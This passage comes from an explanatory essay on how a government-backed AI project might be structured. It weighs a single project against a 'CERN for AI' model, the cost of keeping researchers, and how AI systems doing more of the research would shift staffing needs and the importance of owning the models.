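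The case against a single project is also strong, and the proposal includes much of it. A single project could concentrate power, reduce innovation and become bureaucratic. It would also leave researchers with little choice of employer. Research cited by Fridman shows that when fewer employers compete, they can have more power over the staff who remain. A project that kept its researchers by closing off their alternatives might have trouble attracting new ones, and some people would rather change fields than work for it.

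Other people have proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN is an international organization with its own staff, though many of the scientists who use it work for universities elsewhere. A project that employed its researchers directly wouldn't have to transfer them when it changed contractors. But it couldn't replace a poor operator while keeping the staff, and it would still have to compete with companies that pay in shares.

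### If AI does more of the research

A project that needed fewer researchers would lose less when some of them left. By 2026, Claude was handling more than 80 percent of the production code Anthropic merged, and Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024, according to PitchBook. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's IPO filing as a plan built around AI that improves AI. The company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't build such AI.

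If the invented project needed only 100 researchers instead of 500, replacing their unvested shares would cost $1 billion instead of $5 billion. But these researchers would be the people who chose the research goals, directed the AI and checked its work. Losing any one of them would do more harm to the project, and rivals would want to hire them.

Automation also makes ownership of the models more important. If the outgoing company owned the AI that did most of the research, it could take away most of the project's research capacity in a day, even if every researcher stayed. If the government owned that AI and the computers to run it, a new operator could take over with much of the work still running.

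Investors still put a high price on a small team. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion in funding comes to about $28 million for each of its 43 hires, though much of the money may go to computers.
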